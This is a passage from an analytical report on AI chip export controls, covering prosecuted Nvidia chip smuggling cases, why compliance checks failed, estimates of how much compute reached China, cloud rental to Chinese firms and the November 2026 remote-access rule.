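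The Houston case also shows how an approval can undermine a check. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said China could have the H200, one of the two models Hsu had been smuggling. The judge in the Gong and Yuan case later ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House material on that policy. He withdrew that order in June 2026 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Jurors may well wonder why it was illegal in May to export a chip that the president approved for sale in December.

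In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles accused two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars (the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*). The alleged exports lasted three years and included H100s, according to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. The shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time, so BIS had no application to refuse. The paperwork looked valid when the shipments left, so customs officers had little reason to open the crates.

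Two newer cases follow a similar pattern, though less is public about them. In autumn 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Prosecutors say the machines went through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers (57%) with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, or about 590 chips if each server holds the usual eight. Taiwan's willingness to prosecute matters because American police can't arrest a suspect who stays there.

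Most of these routes include Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and BIS now requires licences for sales to all three, an approval the smugglers did not need. Whether the requirement catches much smuggling will depend on what the licensing officer checks, because the buyer fills in the licence application just as it filled in the earlier paperwork.

### The order that failed

In one prosecuted case, the checks worked before anything shipped. In October 2023 an American acting for a Thai company ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a Californian hardware firm for about $170 million. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

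The seller then began a compliance review. When the buyer asked to add two associates to the emails, the seller noticed that one of their companies was based in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In early February the chipmaker did its own review and couldn't verify the end user in Thailand. The sale fell through. Two months later the same man tried to order another 500 servers using a second Thai company, and that order failed too. This account comes from the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, which announced complaints against three people in March 2026, and so far these are only accusations.

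The signed certificate didn't stop the smugglers, since anybody willing to smuggle chips is willing to sign one. Two companies stopped the first order by looking for evidence the buyer hadn't supplied. The seller did this even though it already held $20 million, so commercial sellers do sometimes police themselves. It probably helped that AI chips were scarce in early 2024, so a chipmaker that lost one customer could soon find another. A seller with unsold stock might be less careful.

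After the first refusal, the buyer tried again with a new company name and a new signature. The seller may have found it easier to refuse the second time because it was dealing with the same man and had the earlier emails, which another seller would not have had. Criminal complaints came two years after the second order, so until then the seller probably knew about the attempt, but most of its competitors did not.

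### A shell company at TSMC

Huawei has been under American trade restrictions since 2019, but it got advanced chips from TSMC by ordering through a shell company. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), which presents a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, puts the number at potentially millions. The check that failed was at TSMC, which accepted the customer as what it claimed to be. The scheme did not require shipping chips to a false address in Malaysia or getting them past a customs officer.

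If one company is the only check at the narrowest part of the supply chain, fooling it once is enough to get everything through, even though that part should be the easiest to control. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm outside the chain that dismantles electronics for its clients, found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor.

BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which created the presumption that foundries must now apply to advanced chips. Warren argued in July 2026 that the government had then accidentally weakened the rule. The rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025, so foundries might again be free to ship to unvetted intermediaries.

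### Case against check

| Case | Seller's review | Papers and customs | Inspection abroad | What exposed it, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Raised holds; executives allegedly got round them | Passed | Company and Commerce both shown replicas | Federal investigation; charges 10 months after the busiest weeks | One guilty plea, one not guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025 | Unclear | BIS visit in June 2025 | Commerce suspicion in 2024; charges in December 2026 | One executive charged with acting for it |
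| Tampa | Supplier is a defendant | Two exports passed | None known | Agents stopped the third and fourth exports; arrests 13 months after the first | Allegations |
| Houston | Allegedly fooled by stand-in buyers | False descriptions passed at first | None known | Agents detained goods; first arrest after 7 months | Hsu and his company guilty; two others plead not guilty |
| Los Angeles | Unclear | Passed; no licence needed | None known | Charges after an alleged three years | Allegations |
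| California, $300 million | Unclear | False papers allegedly passed | Unclear | Arrest in autumn 2026 | Allegations |
| Keelung | Unclear | 74 of 130 servers allegedly reached China | Unclear | Indictment in August 2026 | Allegations |
| Thai orders | Stopped both | Never reached | Never reached | Seller and chipmaker, within 4 months of the first order | Allegations |
| TSMC and Huawei | Factory accepted a shell company | Nothing to catch | None known | A laboratory took a chip apart, October 2024 | New rule in January 2025 |

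In at least five of these nine cases, the goods were allegedly shipped with papers that named a false user or destination. A server on the Supermicro route went through about seven checks: the sales review, the compliance review, three customs services, the company's audit and the Commerce inspection. If each had independently caught 30% of forbidden servers, only about 8% would have got through. But the first five relied mainly on the claim that Company-1 was the user, and the last two relied on what was in Company-1's warehouse. Seven checks that draw on two pieces of evidence work about as well as two independent checks, which would let through 49%.

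The checks that worked relied on evidence the smugglers had not prepared. A chipmaker tried to contact the end user, agents held a crate, and a laboratory opened a processor.

Profit can also make checks fail together. Liaw ran business development at the company whose compliance staff were holding up the orders. His employer had sales of about $22 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, and Company-1 spent $2.5 billion there over two years. If prosecutors are right, the sales and compliance reviews were not separate sign-offs, because people who gained from the sales review could weaken the compliance review. The Tampa supplier is a simpler example, since the person best placed to ask questions was allegedly part of the scheme.

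### Nvidia's part

After the Los Angeles arrests, an Nvidia spokesperson told the BBC that smuggling its chips was "a nonstarter". The company said it sells to well-known partners who help ensure that sales follow the rules. Seven months later, prosecutors charged a board member of Supermicro, one of those partners. Nvidia's argument relied mainly on the partners' checks, and the Supermicro case suggests that the partners needed to be checked too.

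On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would create a new compliance post reporting to the chief executive and the board, according to EconoTimes. The direct line to the board is the useful part, because it lets the officer bypass people who want the sale. It doesn't guarantee compliance, since Liaw sat on Supermicro's board. The announcement leaves open whether the officer can block a shipment and how many staff the post will have.

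Congress had scheduled Jensen Huang for a House session the next day and a Senate hearing on 3 December, both on export controls. The senior Democrats on the House judiciary and foreign affairs committees had already written to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to ask whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators in the Megaspeed case. They also asked whether anyone had halted the inquiry or passed it to the Justice Department. In its public statement, the Justice Department alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

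If a chipmaker can influence an investigation into one of its own customers, the government's check is no longer independent of the seller's. Nothing public shows that this happened. In Megaspeed's case, the seller stopped selling within about a month of the Commerce Department's request for records.

### Few inspectors, larger fines

BIS had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff in 2024 to cover every kind of controlled export. The servers Company-1 bought cost thirteen times that budget. BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in the 2025 fiscal year, about one for every 17 licence applications it handled in 2025. More visits would help, but the Supermicro case shows why the count alone can mislead. An announced visit to a staged warehouse adds to the total, and if the inspector is fooled, it can be recorded as a favourable result.

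The government has relied on punishment instead. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, according to Morales (2026), *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. The sales involved controlled goods and software in general, not AI chips. The fine was half the value of the sales. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million over about $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, or 27%. Two cases can't establish a trend, but penalties are rising, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and a pending bill could raise them further.

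Larger fines are a cheap way to make up for missing inspectors. Suppose a company makes a 10% profit on a forbidden sale and would be fined half the sale's value if caught. The sale is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 20%. At the legal maximum for a BIS civil penalty, usually twice the value of the transaction, that threshold falls to 5%. The lower threshold matters because nobody knows the real chance of detection, and it may be low. Fines may also prompt companies to provide information. Bosch became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy after it cooperated, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

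Critics point out that the government has cut back on training and outreach while raising penalties. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) argues that BIS is engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement, and proposes steps to keep compliance manageable. Doubling the fine will not help a small distributor follow rules it doesn't understand, though the distributor may stop exporting. Threats can also be too vague to act on. In November 2026 President Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries, but gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his own officials.

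Fines also do little to a company like Hao Global, which had virtually no assets for a court to collect. Whoever was behind it could also register another company. Prison is a stronger threat to individuals, who face up to 20 years for violating the export control law, but only if the police can reach them.

Large fines work best on companies like Bosch or Supermicro, which have assets, a reputation and years of future sales to lose. These are also the companies whose checks failed, or allegedly failed, because of the profit motive. A fine big enough to outweigh the profit on a sale gives the sales department a reason to want accurate compliance checks.

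## How many chips got through in total?

Prosecutors can charge people only over shipments that somebody noticed, so court papers can't show the size of the whole trade. Researchers have tried to estimate it by adding up the chips that went missing outside China, and by working out how many the grey market sells inside China. Either way, they have to guess how many chips they missed.

Most estimates are in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured in 8-bit operations per second. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a newer B200 as about two and a half.

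### Chips that went missing

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers the period up to the end of 2025. It starts from twelve cases in indictments and newspaper investigations, the smallest involving a college student with six A100s. Together, the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Supermicro's servers, at 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed's missing chips, at 111,000, make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. Reporters found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in a warehouse or with some other buyer. The December 2026 charges make it more likely that some went to China.

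Epoch AI then reduces the total from this list because some diverted chips may not have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of Supermicro's $2.5 billion of servers did. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million of servers there, but they also say that most of the servers went there. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips arrived. It subtracts roughly another fifth because some allegations may be false or exaggerated.

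The next step scales up the list to account for cases that nobody found. The detection rate is the share of all diverted compute that journalists or investigators have learned about. Epoch AI estimates that it is between 10% and 80%, with a median of about 25%. The estimate draws on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%), not on data about chips. The argument for such high rates is that catching a smuggler once usually exposes their earlier deals too.

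A simple version of the calculation starts with the midpoints of the case ranges, which leave about 190,000 H100-equivalents on the list. Subtracting a fifth leaves about 153,000. If that is a quarter of all the chips that got through, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total. Its median is 530,000, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the simple calculation gives 190,000 at 80% and 1.5 million at 10%. So nearly all the width of the range comes from the detection rate, which is borrowed from tax and fraud investigations.

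### Sellers in China

The other method starts from the buyers' end, in China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal, so dealers advertise and reporters can ask them about their stock. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Those ranges are skewed, with many small dealers and a few very large ones. Their middle values are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips in total. Because some buyers arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI also assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 146,000. The simulation gives 169,000, probably because the few large dealers pull the total up.

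Fewer reporters counted sellers in 2025, so the simulation assumes a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers. It also allows for bigger dealers between April and July, when the American ban on the H20 sent Chinese buyers to the grey market. The *Financial Times* found more than $1 billion of sales in those months, including nearly $400 million by one dealer, Gate of the Era. For the whole period up to the end of 2025, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

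The estimate leaves out possible resale from China to Russia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia. If they do, some chips listed by Chinese dealers don't stay in China.

### Why the two totals must not be added

Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then change hands in China, so the same chip can appear in both counts. Epoch AI therefore averages the two totals, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments include specific quantities. The resulting median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is the figure people usually quote.

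It also corrects for overlap within each count. Gate of the Era's sales are included in the $1 billion, and the list leaves out diversions known to have failed. But nobody knows how many of the servers in the *Financial Times* investigation were also in the Supermicro case that prosecutors later described.

The combined range starts at 290,000, although the separate ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging raises the lower bound because two independent estimates are unlikely to both be very low. These two are not independent, because five of the twelve diversion cases also appear on the resale list. A broker who exaggerated to a reporter would inflate both estimates, just as one forged certificate can mislead several customs officers. A lower bound near 200,000 would be safer. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with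 a diversion estimate whose range starts at 180,000.

The resale count offers a rough test of the borrowed 25% detection rate. If smugglers moved 700,000 H100-equivalents and the reduced list of known cases totals 153,000, investigators have found about 22%. But the resale range is so wide that it fits any detection rate from 7% to 67%.

### Two customs ledgers

Trade statistics don't depend on smugglers' claims or reporters' access. One country's recorded exports to another should match the other's recorded imports. Juniewicz compared the two records for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

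Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Importers in China have little to hide, but exporters in Malaysia have had good reason to hide shipments since 2025, when Malaysia began to require permits for high-performance American AI chips. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that smugglers had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they seized another 30, declared as electric components. If those servers had left the country, Malaysia's figures would have listed them under the wrong heading, or perhaps not at all, since they were passing through a free trade zone.

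Legitimate trade also creates gaps between import and export figures. Importing countries generally record where goods originally came from, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going next. A server assembled in Malaysia, sold to a Singapore wholesaler and then resold to China could count as Malaysian in China's figures without being recorded as a Malaysian export to China. Import values also normally include freight and insurance, but that can explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. A server doesn't necessarily contain restricted chips either. The gap is good evidence that something is wrong on this route, but a poor measure of how many AI chips were shipped along it.

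The $3.2 billion Malaysian gap is equivalent to 128,000 H100s at about $25,000 each, the price in the diversion cases. Supermicro's newer servers were cheaper per unit of compute, at about $17,700 for each H100-equivalent, which would raise the total to 180,000. The gap is therefore about a fifth to a quarter of the 660,000, or less if Chinese importers declared the higher grey-market prices. Many of these chips may already be in the 660,000, since Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, so this figure can't be added to it either.

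### Chips that documents mention by name

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only restricted chips that appear explicitly in records, and found three routes into China. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were hidden in much larger contracts with suppliers that had no credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. On another route, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

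The last route is through company ownership. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS traced the company to a network of owners who may have ties to China. Such ties don't show that the chips went there, so the $4.6 billion should not be counted in a total of smuggled goods.

The two routes with chip counts total about $15 million, or 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its counts are almost certainly too low, because the procurement records cover only about six months and many documents don't name the chip. Its finding is useful mainly for showing that small deliveries to defence-linked buyers continue alongside the big ones.

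### Why the estimates differ

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the earlier view. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 the same two researchers had given even odds that the figure for 2024 would exceed 12,500. Their evidence included 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock in those listings implied about 100,000 H100s, and one Chinese start-up founder had guessed the same number. (They warned that the listings were patchy and probably unreliable.)

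*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, applied the CNAS approach to 2025 and estimated 312,000 H100-equivalents. The same simulation had given 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment, so that one case raised the estimate by 30%.

| Source | What it covers | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
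| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk, including the CNAS figure for 2024 | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Juniewicz | Malaysian route, 2024 and 2025 | $3.2 billion unexplained | None given |
| C4ADS | Named chips on two routes, 2023 to January 2026 | $15 million | A minimum |

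Much of the difference comes from units and dates. The 2024 estimates are close when counted in chips, about 140,000 from CNAS and 169,000 from Epoch AI. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were old A100s, while Epoch AI assumed about a sixth. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that roughly half the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, so it converts 280,000 chips to 480,000 H100-equivalents. CNAS also wrote before the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases came to light.

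The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale method follows the CNAS model. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### Three per cent or a third

The estimated 660,000 smuggled chips are about 3.3% of the world's stock of AI compute, which Epoch AI puts at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The ends of the range give 1.5% and 8%. Epoch AI builds its total from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

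Smuggled chips make up a much larger share of China's own stock. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign companies, about half of them as H20s, and that Chinese companies made another 904,000. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to about 2 million, of which about 33% were smuggled. Across the range of smuggling estimates, that share runs from 18% to 54%.

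The two percentages differ by a factor of ten because the world has about ten times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds a similar ratio from customs records, with about 10% of AI compute since 2022 going to China and 72% to the United States.

Both percentages depend on more than the amount of smuggling. If Nvidia had legally sold China another million H100-equivalents, the smuggled share of China's stock would have fallen to 22%, even with the same number of chips smuggled. Controls that block legal sales effectively therefore make smuggling look larger. The world percentage also falls whenever Microsoft or Google builds another data centre in America.

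The one-third estimate also depends on how well Chinese chips perform. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that this ranking uses rated performance, which may not match real use. If domestic chips delivered half their rated performance, the smuggled share would be 42%. Counting the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies may rent abroad would instead lower the share to about 22%.

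Culper Research, a short seller, alleged that Chinese demand drove more than 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in Nvidia's 2026 fiscal year, Benzinga reported. That figure isn't comparable to the 3% because it combines illegal diversion with sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may be lawful. As a short seller, Culper also profits if the allegation lowers Nvidia's share price.

### Working back to the catch rate

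It is tempting to treat 660,000 as a test of the checks. The number of chips that got through is the number smugglers attempted to move, multiplied by the share that passed. With *A* for attempts and *C* for the share that all the checks together stop,

660,000 = *A* × (1 − *C*).

Nobody observes *A*, the number of H100-equivalents smugglers tried to move. The checks stopped about a third of them if *A* was one million, and 87% if it was five million.

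| Attempted (H100-equivalents) | Share stopped if 290,000 passed | Share stopped if 660,000 passed | Share stopped if 1.6 million passed | Catch rate of each check, if 660,000 passed two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 59% | 6% | Impossible | 3% |
| 1 million | 71% | 34% | Impossible | 19% |
| 2 million | 86% | 67% | 20% | 43% |
| 5 million | 94% | 87% | 68% | 64% |

The last column assumes two checks because the seven on the Supermicro route relied on only two pieces of evidence. With seven independent checks, two million attempts would imply that each caught only 15%. The totals also can't show which check is weak, because an overall catch rate of 67% fits two mediocre checks as well as it fits one good check followed by several useless ones.

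The detection rate measures how often somebody eventually learns of a diversion, even if the chips got through, as most of those on Epoch AI's list of detected cases did. It therefore doesn't show how many chips got through in total.

The known failed attempts, counting the orders and seizures in the prosecuted cases and the two Malaysian seizures, involved roughly 12,000 chips if every server held eight. The documented diversions involved 157,000, so the checks caught about 7% of the combined total. The true rate is probably higher, because the public rarely hears when a seller turns down a suspicious order. If the public learned of only one in ten of the chips that the checks stopped, then the checks stopped about 120,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips arrived, which would make the catch rate 20%. If the public learned of only one in a hundred, the rate would be 72%.

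Malaysia's seizures suggest that customs officers intercept only a small share of smuggled chips. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June. The 102 servers in the two seizures were worth about $25 million, while unexplained trade on the same route averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024 and 2025. Even if that trade fell by half in 2026, the seized servers would account for only about 3% of its value.

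Prices give a better clue, since revenue from the chips that arrive has to cover the cost of those that don't. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the maker's price. At those prices, a smuggler loses money if more than a third to a half of the chips fail to arrive. In one reported deal, servers that would have cost about $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup that covers the loss of at most 22% of the servers. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost not much more than chips bought legally in the United States, and arrived within weeks.

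So the checks after payment, mainly customs and inspections, probably stopped well under half of the goods. We can infer much less from prices about the checks before payment, because a refused buyer loses time but no hardware and can order elsewhere. If ten sellers refuse him and the eleventh accepts, he still gets all his chips even though ten of his eleven attempts failed.

### Do the controls work?

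The controls also deter some attempts entirely, and no catch rate includes those. This deterrence is the best argument that the controls largely work. China had about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and would have had about 7% without smuggling. If it would have reached 20% without the controls, they halved its share despite the smuggling. If it would have reached only 12%, they cut its share by about a sixth. Nobody knows what the share would have been, although demand for smuggled chips at double the price suggests that Chinese companies wanted far more than they could get.

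Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so China's domestic production can't yet make up the shortfall. Many of the smuggled chips are scattered, and one dealer described typical orders of 200 to 300. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia won't service them, which makes large clusters harder to run. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it added another 660,000 H100-equivalents about every eight days in 2026.

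However, 660,000 H100-equivalents is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American AI lab, had at the end of 2025. A government that expected the controls to leave Chinese labs without the chips for frontier work could not be comfortable with that. The flow also grew from about 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because of the H20 ban, though the recent arrests may have slowed the trade since then.

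The leak arguably matters most for buyers who need few chips, because a shortage that hurts a company seeking 100,000 chips for a data centre is only a minor nuisance to a military laboratory that wants fifty. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found a network of 374 companies supplying advanced Nvidia chips to the armed forces years after the controls began. He concluded that the controls caused friction and shortages without stopping access.

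## Can cloud providers check who is using the chips?

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them. It can open an account with a data-centre company in Malaysia, send its programs and data over the internet, and get back a trained model. The chips never leave the building, and customs officers and inspectors have nothing to find because the seller, buyer and address all match the paperwork.

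This was also legal until November 2026. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network did not fall under its export rules, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip controls of October 2022 did not change those opinions. A Chinese lab could therefore rent ten thousand H100s without a licence, even though it needed one to buy a single H100.

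Parekh (2026), in the investor's newsletter *AI*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on the giant Malaysian data centres that have become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. He argues that the US government chose most of this system, and for good reasons. One reason might be that a data centre operator can cut off a customer, while nobody can recall a chip once it is in China, though this only helps if the operator knows who the customer is.

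### How much Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most they could conceivably rent. King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't run clouds, and what the leading American labs use, which leaves about 9 million. The lower figure is the total of the deals that journalists have uncovered. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure, and ChinaTalk's simulation gives about 1 million.

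The true figure could be higher or lower than 670,000, because reporters don't find every deal and some reported deals may be for capacity that operators have promised but not yet switched on. King knows of no provider that gives the number to the public or to the US government.

Even the low figure is about as large as the estimated total of smuggled chips. King estimates that it would raise China's compute by more than 60%, which implies a starting stock of about 1.1 million chips. If smuggled chips are included, China's stock is about 2 million and the increase is about a third.

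### From banks to clouds

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out compute to establish who their customers are, as banks have long had to do. The rule would apply only above a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and the government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report high-risk ones. The government would need enough technical staff to run the scheme with industry, and allies would need to adopt something similar.

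Cloud providers' best argument is that they keep control after the sale. They can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend the account at any time. Suppose a provider reviews its large customers every three months, and each review independently catches 30% of the remaining forbidden ones. After a year, 24% of the forbidden customers would be left. To be independent, each review needs new evidence, such as where people log in from and who pays the bills. A server that has been sold and shipped is checked far less often.

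In January 2024 BIS proposed a similar but much broader rule. It would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to collect their foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would have applied to rentals of any size, including a small server rented by someone in Portugal to host a website.

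The proposal rested partly on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. It also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so part of its legal basis remained. BIS seems never to have made the rule final. If it had, providers would have been reporting by the time King wrote in May 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control law (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*) to stop foreign entities from using controlled items through a cloud network without a BIS licence (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (bill tracker The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Senator David McCormick had introduced a companion bill the month before (wtfvote.us, *Remote Access Security Act*). Both went to the Senate Banking Committee.

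The Act needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, and twenty months after its introduction one of the three had approved it. That may change quickly. On 3 December 2026 the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a slate of chip bills for the year-end defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Senator Jim Banks said a few days later that the defence bill already contained export-control legislation by McCormick and others (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026), and the Act may well be part of it. Including the Act in the defence bill would be an example of Elinor Bowen's packaging tactic. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so a measure inside it is much more likely to pass than a measure alone.

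### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before Congress did, publishing *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. Commerce relied on the 2018 law to skip the usual notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a thing (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

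The rule controls the supply of chips to cloud providers and doesn't treat renting out those chips as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt.

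"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, added up over all the chips involved. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.

The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers drawing a little under a megawatt. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them reach the threshold and fill fewer than five racks.

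A threshold of 758 H100s is low by the standards of earlier policy. Biden's 2023 order set the reporting threshold for computing clusters at roughly 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times as high. If they ran at 35% of peak speed, a fair guess for large training runs, 758 H100s would need about two and a half years to do the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023. So a tenant just under the threshold can fine-tune models and serve many users, but can't train anything near the frontier in a useful time. A military laboratory that wants fifty chips is also far below the threshold.

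Three definitions determine how much the rule catches.

In US export law, *knowledge* includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials may infer it when a company ignores facts in front of it or deliberately avoids learning them. A server maker that sells to an operator whose website advertises to Beijing AI labs can't plead ignorance. But the test works much better against careless sellers than against customers who lie, because a seller that asks for a tenant list, gets a convincing false one and finds nothing odd in it doesn't have knowledge.

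Linked data centres count as one. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with five halls, each renting 200 H100s to Chinese customers, is over the threshold only if the halls are linked. The firm suggests that operators consider separating these customers' compute from everyone else's.

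The *ultimate parent* is the company at the top of the chain of ownership, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese, just as it does when it buys chips. Sellers, data centres and foreign chip factories must look for direct or indirect ownership and control as part of their due diligence.

The control also applies to transfers after the first sale. If a data centre fills up with Chinese tenants two years later, whoever makes the new transfer needs a licence, even if they had nothing to do with the original purchase. A foreign server maker also cannot claim an exemption because American parts make up only a small share of its product, though US export rules often allow one.

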